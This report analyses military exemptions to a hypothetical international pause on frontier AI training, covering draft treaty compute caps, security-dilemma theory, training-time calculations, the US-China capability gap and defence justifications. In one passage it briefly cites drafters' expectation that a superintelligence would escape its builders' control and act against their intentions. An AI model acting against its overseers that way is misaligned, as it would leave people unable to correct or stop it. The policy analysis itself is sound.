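# Military exemptions to an AI pause and the risk that rivals follow

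## What a military exemption to an AI pause is, and why rivals might copy it

An AI pause, sometimes called a moratorium, is an agreement between states to stop training AI systems above a stated limit. A military exemption is one party's claim that its armed forces or security services may do what the pause forbids, while that state stays in the agreement. Rival states would then have to decide whether to tolerate the claim, oppose it or claim exemptions of their own. If enough of them claimed exemptions, the agreement would still exist but would no longer stop anyone from training these systems.

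No AI pause has ever been in force, so no military exemption to one has been tried. The evidence comes instead from treaty texts drafted by researchers, theories about how states react to each other's arms, the history of older arms agreements, and the current conduct of governments and AI companies. Drafts and theories can show why copying an exemption would make sense to a rival, but not how often it would happen.

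### What a pause would forbid

The meaning of an exemption depends on the rule it suspends, and two draft treaties spell out such a rule. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, with today's methods would end in human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a longer version with a commentary on each article. Both groups of drafters want a halt and call their numbers best guesses.

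The drafters limit training by compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used in a training run. Scher and colleagues explain that the drafters would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Under Article IV, each state agrees not to conduct any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (a trillion trillion operations) or permit one within its jurisdiction. Post-training, the further training of an existing model, is capped at a tenth of that, 10²³ FLOP. States must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and open them to monitoring. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval.

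The 10²⁴ cap is strict by recent standards. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above it by mid-2025, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times as much compute. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth around $500,000 in 2025, would need about two years to reach the cap, and the drafters would confine every larger cluster to declared, monitored sites. The post-training cap is lower because many of the models above 10²⁴ are already free to download. No treaty can recall them, but inspectors can try to stop anyone from strengthening them much.

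The parties are states, and the cap covers their own training runs, so a defence ministry must follow the same rule as a company. Much military AI work could still continue. An army could keep running its existing models on monitored chips and adapt them with post-training below the cap. An exemption would also let it train new systems, or greatly strengthen old ones, at a scale forbidden to everyone else.

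A military might also want an exemption solely to protect its secrets. To get a mid-sized training run approved, a state must hand over its training code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. In Scher and colleagues' version, American and Chinese inspectors must both be present at the facility and approve the run in writing. Few defence ministries would welcome such scrutiny, even for a modest system.

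Both drafts already provide a legal way to exceed the cap. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, an international agency can authorise "carveouts" by a two-thirds vote of its Executive Council. The council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, so a carveout needs ten votes. The draft's examples are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, all civilian. The agency keeps oversight of any run it allows above 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues give the decision to a technical body, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

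The list of examples ends with "other activities", so a state could ask for a military carve-out. It would have to persuade the agency's head that the work was safe, win ten votes (or, in the longer version, avoid a veto by its main rival), and then accept inspectors. A state that claims an exemption does so to avoid asking for permission.

Neither text exempts armed forces. The closest provision is Article VII, which lets monitoring vary with a site's sensitivity for national security. Scher and colleagues suggest more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. They grant that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring of their data centres at all, but still insist on checking that those centres do no prohibited work. They also worry that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair. Under this concession, the cap stays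 the same for everyone, but rivals see less of what happens inside military buildings.

### Exemption, invocation, violation, withdrawal

A state can end up training above the cap in four ways, which differ most in what its rivals know at the time.

| Act | What the state does | Still a party? | What rivals know | Position under the drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption written in beforehand | Negotiates a clause for its armed forces before signing | Yes | The terms, since they agreed to them | Neither draft has such a clause |
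| Invocation | Claims after signing, openly or by conduct, that its forces may exceed the cap | Yes | That the state claims the right, but perhaps not what it is training | A breach |
| Secret violation | Trains above the cap while professing to comply | Yes | Nothing, until spies, inspectors or a whistleblower find out | A breach |
| Withdrawal | Gives notice and leaves | No, after 12 months | The date and the stated reason | Lawful, on condition that the state gives up its large chip clusters |

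A government that bars inspectors from a defence data centre and cites national security has invoked an exemption, whether or not it uses the word. A secret violation can also become an invoked exemption if a whistleblower exposes the training run and the government responds that the country's safety required it.

A state may withdraw openly if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, but the agreement makes this difficult. During the 12-month notice period, it must either disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or move them abroad under approved control. After that, it remains exposed to Protective Actions, which can include military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues want these barriers because, if one country left and raced to superintelligence, others might follow.

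Leaving on those terms defeats the purpose for a government that wants stronger military AI. Claiming an exemption looks better, since the drafters reserve supervised AI chips for parties, and a state that stays in can try to keep its hardware while it argues about the rule. The barriers to withdrawal may therefore push a determined state towards claiming an exemption, though this is an inference from the text. Scher and colleagues comment on states that withdraw, but not on states that stay and claim an exception.

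### The security dilemma

The main theoretical reason to expect copying is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. The others respond, and all may end up worse off than if nobody had begun. This can happen even if no state is aggressive, because no authority above states protects them, so each has to prepare for what its neighbour could do, whatever the neighbour intends. John Herz named the dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), and Robert Jervis worked out its conditions in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

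If a country that fears invasion stations an armoured brigade near its border, the neighbouring government can count the tanks but cannot see their orders. The tanks could also be used to invade, so the neighbour moves up a brigade of its own. The first country now faces more tanks than before, and takes them as proof that it was right to worry. Jervis argued that this problem is worst where attack has the advantage over defence and where outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

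A military exemption to an AI pause creates the same trap as an ordinary arms race, but one that is harder to escape because AI work is harder to observe than tanks. Satellites can identify a data centre with more than about 10,000 advanced chips by its size, power supply and heat, but they cannot show what the chips are computing. The pause also raises the stakes, because the exempt state advances while its rivals have agreed to stop, whereas in an ordinary arms race all sides keep building.

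### How one exemption could lead to others

A cascade is a sequence in which one state's exemption leads a second to claim its own, and each new claim makes the next more likely. Its four steps are claim, suspicion, counter-claim and collapse. In a hypothetical example, the United States and China have both signed Scher and colleagues' version, and the United States claims an exemption first. The logic would be the same if China did.

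The US government claims a military exemption when it announces that the Pentagon will train AI models above the cap to defend American networks, and that inspectors may no longer enter the data centres involved.

Suspicion would follow almost at once, and the treaty text would add to it. Article II requires the parties to assume that unauthorised training above the cap aims at superintelligence, so the text gives no weight to a defensive explanation. Beijing could demand a clarification, due within five days, and request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. In the book's draft, a simple majority of the 15-member council could order the inspection. The longer version requires consensus, and its council begins with only the United States and China, so Washington could block an inspection of its own site. Trust would already be low. Scher and colleagues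 expect each of the two powers to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they warn that suspicion of covert development could cause the framework to collapse.

Chinese leaders now face a choice that the same commentary foresees for any government under a pause, between the risk that another project reaches superintelligence and the risk of abandoning the agreement to build it themselves. The counter-claim offers them an easy way out. Washington has already supplied the justification and can hardly object when Beijing uses it too. Beijing can make the claim without believing that the American programme is offensive, as long as it cannot rule that out.

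Once two powers have exemptions, every state that still complies gives up as much as before and gets less in return, and a third state can justify an exemption more easily than the second did. Companies in the exempt countries will ask why they must stop when their militaries need not. Some governments may formally withdraw from the pause, but others may just stop reporting their training runs, so the pause could collapse quietly.

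Each step in this chain rests on argument. Scher and colleagues warn that others might follow if one party withdraws. Extending that warning to exemptions takes a further but small inference, because a rival faces the same training run in either case.

The chain also assumes that rivals see the exempt programme as an advantage, and there is serious reason to doubt this. Both texts' drafters think nobody would win a race to superintelligence, because they expect whoever builds it to lose control of it, so that it acts against its builders' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Scher and colleagues call the incentive to cheat illusory for that reason. Leaders who agreed would try to shut down the American programme instead of copying it, while leaders who expected to control what they built would copy it. A forecast about exemptions therefore depends partly on what rival governments believe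 about loss of control, which could change during a pause.

### Where things stood in September 2026

No pause was in force in September 2026, but calls to slow down were growing. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged his industry to slow the pace of development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly backed him (Scripps News, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). On 23 September Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council that their companies would slow down if safety required it. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. These company pledges and proposals do not bind any army. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the same meeting that the race "is not a law of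 nature". He was answering companies that say they are trapped in the race, but a government could make the same excuse by citing the security dilemma.

President Donald Trump had taken the opposite position a day earlier, telling the UN General Assembly that he rejected international efforts to regulate AI and would not "stifle growth". His administration's June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary process for developers to share their most advanced models with the government before public release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

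Trump also proposed at the UN renaming AI "super intelligence", and his administration has since used the phrase for AI in general. Researchers, and the drafters of treaties and bills, reserve "superintelligence" for systems that surpass human ability. An American official who promises to lead in super intelligence may therefore mean only the AI already on sale, but a rival government could easily think the official means systems that surpass human ability.

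The most far-reaching bill in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and halt advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is staffed and has written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their charters. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The halt would apply only in the United States, though the bill would commit the country to seeking an international agreement. Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping. The AI dialogue that the US and Chinese governments announced two days later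 provides for talks but does not limit training.

The sponsors' public descriptions do not settle whether the bill would bind the Pentagon. In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar write that "no person or entity may develop or deploy" such systems. Neither the summary nor their release at introduction, which the Orlando Advocate carried as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, mentions the Department of Defense or a military exception. The quoted phrase may not cover the Pentagon, because American courts presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless the text shows otherwise, as the Supreme Court did in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). The answer would then depend on how the bill defines "entity". The penalties suggest that the sponsors had companies in mind, since they include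 the loss of a charter, which a cabinet department does not have. If Congress passed the bill and courts read it as excluding the armed forces, American companies would have to stop while the Pentagon could continue, and Beijing would face a military exemption it had no chance to negotiate.

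## How far an exempt project could pull ahead, and how fast

A rival's alarm at a military exemption would depend on how much the exempt state could gain before anyone responded. That gain depends on how many chips the project has, how long it trains, how good its algorithms are, and how far ahead or behind the state was when the pause began. The effect of chips and training time can be calculated, but algorithms and the starting gap are harder to measure, and estimates of them differ considerably.

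### From chips to training time

The compute in a training run is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each chip, times the share of that speed the cluster achieves, times the length of the run. Clusters reach only part of their peak speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100 (ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*). In the more precise 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second (990 TFLOP/s).

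Suppose a defence ministry puts 100,000 H100-equivalents on one training run and achieves 35% of their peak speed:

100,000 × (990 × 10¹²) × 0.35 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

At that rate the run passes the draft treaties' cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight hours, so the ministry could break the cap overnight, between two visits from an inspector. It would need about 167 days to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated size of the run behind Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) listed that run as the largest known in September 2025.

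Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in July 2026, but companies often keep their compute figures secret. Epoch also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, counting from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached around 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026.

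Informal estimates are lower, though they are guesses by outsiders. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *My picture of the present in AI* calculates that 200,000 H100s, running for three months at 40% of peak in 8-bit arithmetic, would perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, and considers about 10²⁷ reasonable for Anthropic's Mythos model. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, uses 1.3 × 10²⁷ for 2026 and projects 2 × 10²⁸ by 2028.

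The table applies the same calculation to two real sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, that is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 would therefore hold roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

| Cluster, at 35% of peak | 10²⁴ FLOP (the cap) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit (2026 guess) |
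|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, 81,000 | 10 hours | 206 days | 268 days |
| Worked example, 100,000 | 8 hours | 167 days | 217 days |
| Colossus 2, about 1.2 million | 42 minutes | 14 days | 19 days |

The 8-bit column assumes that chips run twice as fast in that format, as an H100 does. All the times assume that a site drops its other work and that one run can use every chip efficiently. Such efficiency is optimistic for a cluster of a million chips. H100-equivalents also don't account for memory or the links between chips. The final run is only part of the work, because developers test many training recipes beforehand and do further training and safety checks afterwards.

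### What the compute buys

More compute does not reliably produce a better model. Grok 4 scores 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about an eighth as much compute as Grok 4, though it labels its compute estimates for both models speculative. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 145 and used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the cluster in the worked example could perform in a day and a half.

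Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements, and notes that the large companies spend heavily on experiments to find such improvements. A defence ministry with chips but no leading researchers could end up with a mediocre model after its 167 days. If it contracted the work to a leading company, it would also get that company's algorithms.

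According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A project that kept up that pace for 167 days would gain roughly six points, compared with about eight between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But several companies competing with growing budgets produced this trend, and one military project might not match it once everyone else had stopped.

An exempt project might also advance faster. *AI breakout time* (2026), an essay proposing that a pause should keep every state years away from dangerous AI, argues that better models speed up the development of their successors. Going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous system would then take less time than going from 60% to 80%. If so, a month of exempt training produces more progress the closer the frozen frontier already is to danger. The essay does not measure this effect.

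### The starting gap between the United States and China

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers could not follow American work. They follow it in ways such as distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), buying training data cheaply once American companies have used it, and picking up published or leaked techniques.

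The shorter estimate rests on Epoch's comparison of model scores, in which Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The longer one starts from work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation erases about half of that lead.

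Each step has weaknesses. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models internal for months, so one ChinaTalk writer would add two months to the American lead. Evidence on how much distillation helps is thin, and the institute relies on experiments that the Chinese company DeepSeek published with its R1 model. American companies are also trying to block distillation. Anthropic says it has early evidence that its safeguards cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them.

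The size of the gap between leading and trailing models is itself uncertain. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include many of China's strongest, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its index. At 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take nearly seven months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that scores rise in jumps as new models are released, so the estimated gap depends on whether a trailing model is compared with the next model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth curve. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses ratings based on human votes, which in March 2026 put Alibaba 54 points behind Anthropic and in the same top tier.

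The 13 to 14 month figure is probably the more relevant one for an exempt military project. The project would have little reason to release its models, so rivals would have nothing new to distil and fewer leaks to learn from. An American military exemption could therefore widen the gap both by training new models and by removing the help that has kept China close.

### How long a rival would need to catch up

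If China claimed the exemption and the United States kept to the pause, the gap would shrink. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a case like this, with a follower that keeps advancing after the leader has halted. The follower makes progress through its own research, at speed *a*, and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader, which closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap *G* each month. In the simple version with constant speeds, the catch-up time is

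*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

Diffusion weakens as the gap closes, so the follower catches up more slowly near the end. In Gan's fuller version, where research speeds up over time, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up.

That margin shrinks as the pause goes on, because Gan assumes that each side's stock of chips keeps growing. A follower that resumes training one year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that resumes after two years would catch up in 5.7 months. If inspectors took ten months to discover the training, the leader could respond in time if the follower had resumed at the start of the pause, but not if it had resumed a year later. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up if it resumed at the start of the pause.

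Gan calls the numbers illustrative. He took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so his model can't be used to confirm them. He also treats the rival drawing level as the loss that matters. With the same inputs, a leader that resumes after 36 months still reaches the final milestone first, so a Chinese exemption would be decisive only if Beijing could use a temporary lead.

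An American exemption, by contrast, would widen the existing gap. If China starts seven months behind and takes four months to respond, while the American project advances at its usual pace, the gap grows to 11 months. China then has to close it with fewer chips and little American work to copy. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2028 would be only about 11% of Nvidia's, even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need. Copying the exemption might keep the gap from growing indefinitely, but on these figures it would not close the gap.

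Response time also depends on how quickly data centres can be built. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) uses construction times to decide how much notice a state should give before leaving a pause. He imagines that a country outside the agreement has just acquired enough chips to train at the limit and started building a data centre, and that members need to be able to leave before it overtakes them. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months to build, and the fastest frontier facility so far took about four, so he recommends four months' notice. That is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study, and a third of the notice in Scher and colleagues' draft.

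Finke's reasoning depends on members being unable to prevent or predict the outsider's build-up, on construction not getting faster, and on a limit near the scale of a current frontier run. If the cap were 10²⁴ FLOP instead, about 275 H100s running at 35% of peak could reach it in four months, and a site that size would not require gigawatt-scale construction.

His four months would not protect anyone against an exemption, because a state that claims one need not give notice and may already have its data centre. In four months, the cluster in the worked example would perform about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly three-quarters of Grok 4's estimated total. Construction times matter more for a rival that has to respond. China could start at once at Horinger, where matching Grok 4's compute would take about seven months, but a state without a large cluster would have to build one first.

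### A pause built into the chips

How far an exempt project could pull ahead also depends on whether the pause removes the chips needed for training. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Governments would register and monitor the older chips, then phase them out. In Nautilus, co-authors William Fithian and Wesley Holliday explain that the plan relies on a narrow chip supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced lithography machines, which print the chips, and it depends on one German company for the optics.

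A ministry that wants an exemption from an ordinary compute cap only has to let a run continue past the limit, but under the hardwired pause it would need hardware that other states are trying to eliminate. Early on, it could refuse to hand over part of its existing stock, though a thorough census would reveal a missing block of 100,000 chips. Once the old chips were gone, it would have to restart production, which requires machines and materials from several countries. Those governments could refuse, so the ministry would need either their consent or years of work to replace what they supply.

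The plan's nearest equivalent to an exemption, as described in Mint, is its "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work. A military could apply to use one, but it would have to give up the secrecy that makes an exemption attractive. The plan also assumes that the United States and China each want a pause so long as they can verify that the other has stopped. A state that claims an exemption no longer fits that assumption.

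The weak point is the transition to inference-only chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that suitable chips were one to four years away, and warned that buyers could probably convert some current inference chips to training easily. Until the new chips arrive, governments would depend on monitoring, and Fithian says the tools for that are still in development. He does think the scale of frontier training makes cheating easier to detect, since GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model in autumn 2026, probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. The 2025 paper accepts that cheating would get easier as training algorithms become more efficient. A state that wanted an exemption would therefore find it easiest to claim one in the first few years, before the old chips disappear.

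### Narrow and open exemptions

Governments could also limit what an exemption covers. A narrow exemption would let the military fine-tune existing models, for example on classified data, up to a compute ceiling, while an open one would let it train new frontier models. Many military uses need neither kind of exemption, since armies could keep running their existing models under a pause.

A narrow exemption is safer only if the ceiling is low. Epoch's frontier trend of 14 points a year dates from the first reasoning models, which developers create largely by training an existing model further. Models without that training have improved by only six points a year. Turning DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, six times the post-training cap in Scher and colleagues' draft. The cluster in the worked example could do that training in under five hours. R1 scored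 about three points higher than a later update of V3, although the margins of error overlap.

Rivals would also need a reason to believe that the project would stay under the ceiling. A promise to stop at 10²⁴ FLOP would do little to reassure them if the ministry had 100,000 chips, because it could pass that figure in about eight hours. With 1,000 chips, it would need 33 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about 46 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. A credible narrow exemption would therefore limit the number of chips at the site as well as the size of each run, and would count successive rounds of fine-tuning on the same model toward one total.

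Even fine-tuning would be difficult under the hardwired pause, because it is a form of training and would need some of the old chips. The plan also allows chips with one approved model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) built into the circuits, and these could not run a fine-tuned version.

An open exemption gives rivals no such assurance. The exempt project could use all the compute it has. Its researchers would also need to be free of any restrictions on improving algorithms, such as those *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes. Their discoveries would accumulate in secret, and each would make the next training run more productive. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility of a middle option, in which a highly secure and monitored project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks) continues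 during a global moratorium. It treats the conditions under which this would be safe as an open research question.

### Why a better model is not yet a stronger army

A lead in models becomes a military lead only when armed forces can use them. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls an American lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" in military terms because armed forces take years to adopt AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told it that the Pentagon's main obstacle is the gap between a prototype and a system that people trust in operations. Closing that gap takes clean data, secure computers, clear lines of authority and integration with older equipment. OpenAI's models reach the Pentagon only through the cloud, so troops cannot build them into weapons or use them where an enemy has cut the connection. The claims about slow adoption are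 the judgement of practitioners and journalists, and nobody has measured the delay for frontier models.

Estes also argues that once models are good enough, the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them faster and has better operational data. On that view, a narrow exemption for adapting existing models might help an army more than an open one in the first years. A rival that looked only at training compute would miss this advantage.

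Software is the main exception to the slow timetable. A model that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks can work from the data centre where its developers trained it, without new vehicles or retrained soldiers. A model that writes code well can help build its successor, so a lead in coding may grow before any soldier uses it. ChinaTalk judges that coding by AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, is the field where China is closest to the United States. So coding, where a lead would matter soonest, is also where an exempt American project would start with its smallest lead.

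## Testing the claim that the exemption is needed for defence

A government that wants to keep training AI during a pause will probably say the training is needed for defence. American officials already make this argument against any slowdown. They are not asking for a military exemption, but they could use the same argument for one if a pause came.

### The case for continuing

On 23 September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital intelligence officer, acknowledged that AI carries risks but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", MeriTalk reported. If American developers stopped and Chinese ones did not, American forces would face steadily better AI while their own tools stayed the same. Stanley said that up to two million people a week now use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for frontier models, compared with perhaps 80,000 people in the department who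 used AI before it. A military that relies so heavily on these systems has more to lose by falling behind.

Stanley's objection depends on the word "unilateral". He was speaking amid calls for American developers to slow down, but a pause between states would bind China too. As long as China complied, the United States would not be disarming alone. The objection would apply again if the United States came to believe that China was training in secret.

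Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the AI relationship with China, is more specific about the threat. On 20 November, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, he said that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In September he had gone further, saying that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" and America's large defence budget would not protect the country (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*).

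The cyber-defence argument is that defenders need models at least as good as the attackers'. Large programs contain undiscovered flaws, and a strong model can search code for them much faster than people can. Whoever finds a flaw can either repair it or use it to break in. If attackers' models keep improving while defenders' models stand still, attackers will find more and more flaws that defenders have missed.

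Supporters of this argument can point to Anthropic's Mythos model. In May 2026, AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reported that Mythos had exposed major security flaws and that banks were making urgent repairs. The Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks and planned to help smaller ones next. Officials also feared that criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt financial markets. This fits poorly with Bessent's later claim, quoted in Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, because the model that alarmed officials in May was American.

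Fear of a secret foreign project adds urgency, since inspectors can never prove that no hidden cluster exists. American advocates of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as "the super", reasoned similarly: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Their opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses this dispute to show that a state can wait to see what its rival does if it could survive being cheated, but will respond to the first ambiguous sign if it expects one betrayal to ruin it. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter puts the United States in the second position.

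Beijing could use every part of this argument. Washington restricts the chips that China can buy, most of the strongest models are American, and a Chinese bank has as much reason as an American one to worry about a model like Mythos. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. This is an outside analyst's account of the military's aims, and faster decisions would help an attacker as much as a defender.

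### Jervis's four cases

Whether a defensive exemption has to alarm rivals depends on two conditions from Jervis. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. The second is distinguishability, or how well outsiders can tell attack from defence. Combining the two conditions gives four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell attack from defence** | Even peaceful states arm for attack, and a crisis gives each a reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 comes closest. | Arming still worries neighbours, but it protects a state more than it threatens others. Most of history fits here. |
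| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get some warning, but aggression may be easy. An example would be missile submarines that an enemy could reliably find. | Peaceful states can protect themselves without alarming anyone. An example would be missile submarines that no enemy could find. |

Jervis argues that an advantage for defence only softens the security dilemma, while a visible difference between attack and defence nearly removes it. His example is nuclear missiles. In the 1970s, land-based missiles could destroy either cities in retaliation or the other side's missiles in a first strike, so a large arsenal showed little about its owner's intentions. Submarine-launched missiles were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and could not be used against other submarines, so each side could build as many as it liked without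 weakening the other's ability to retaliate.

Many weapons are harder to classify. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga joked that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis concedes that no simple definition works, but he thinks some cases are clear. A fort cannot occupy a neighbour's land, though it can shelter troops who later do so. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

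### What a claim reveals about motives

The political scientist Charles Glaser refined the theory in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) by distinguishing states that want only security from "greedy" states, which have other reasons to expand. When a state builds arms, its rival may feel less safe both because the rival is now relatively weaker and because it suspects the builder of greed. Glaser also criticises assuming the worst. If a peaceful state and a greedy one would both have built the same weapon, he argues, a rival learns nothing new from the weapon about which kind of state it faces.

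A rival learns little from the claim that a military exemption is needed for defence, because frightened and ambitious governments would both make it. The details of the exemption are more informative, because a government that only feared attack would have less reason to train a much larger model than its stated purpose requires, or to keep the model after the danger had passed. Jervis gives an example from January 1939, when Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was rearming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what further arms were for.

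Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor* that the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it, while an insecure state presents the harder problem of the security dilemma. Other states that misjudge a claimant's motive could confirm an insecure claimant's fears by threatening it, or give a greedy one time to pull ahead by reassuring it.

A peaceful state may fail to prove that it is peaceful because, as *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* points out, a state often has to make itself more vulnerable to show its motives. A defence ministry that opened its data centre to foreign inspectors would reassure them, but it might also show them where its networks were weak. Refusing inspection is therefore evidence of bad intentions, though not proof. A peaceful state may also want offensive tools, such as a model that breaks into foreign networks, to protect allies or to deter attack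 by threatening to strike back.

Some rivalries have causes other than fear. Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that Jervis himself later argued that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War. If two governments want incompatible things, clearer information about each other's weapons will not settle the dispute.

### Can anyone measure the balance?

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) assess whether attack or defence has the advantage by comparing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's forces. If critics are right that nobody can measure this balance, a government can assert whichever balance suits its claim, but Glaser and Kaufmann think critics exaggerate the difficulty.

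That measure does not carry over easily to AI, because a cyberattack takes no territory. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several other meanings of the balance, including how much damage attackers can do, how vulnerable a state is to coercion, and how difficult attack and defence are. These meanings can lead to conflicting conclusions. For example, a small state with cheap tools may be able to threaten many digital targets in an advanced country, even if most of its attacks fail.

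Leaders can also misjudge whether attack or defence has the advantage, even when historians later find the answer clear. Europe's leaders in 1914 thought attack had a big advantage, but Jervis believes the technology favoured defence. Van Evera argues that war is more likely when conquest is easy, but considers false beliefs that conquest is easy the more urgent problem. A government that overestimates what a rival's model could do might claim an exemption it doesn't need.

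There is at least a rough theory for software. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled cyberattacks that exploit software flaws and found that when both sides invest more, attackers gain at first, but defenders gain once investment is high enough.

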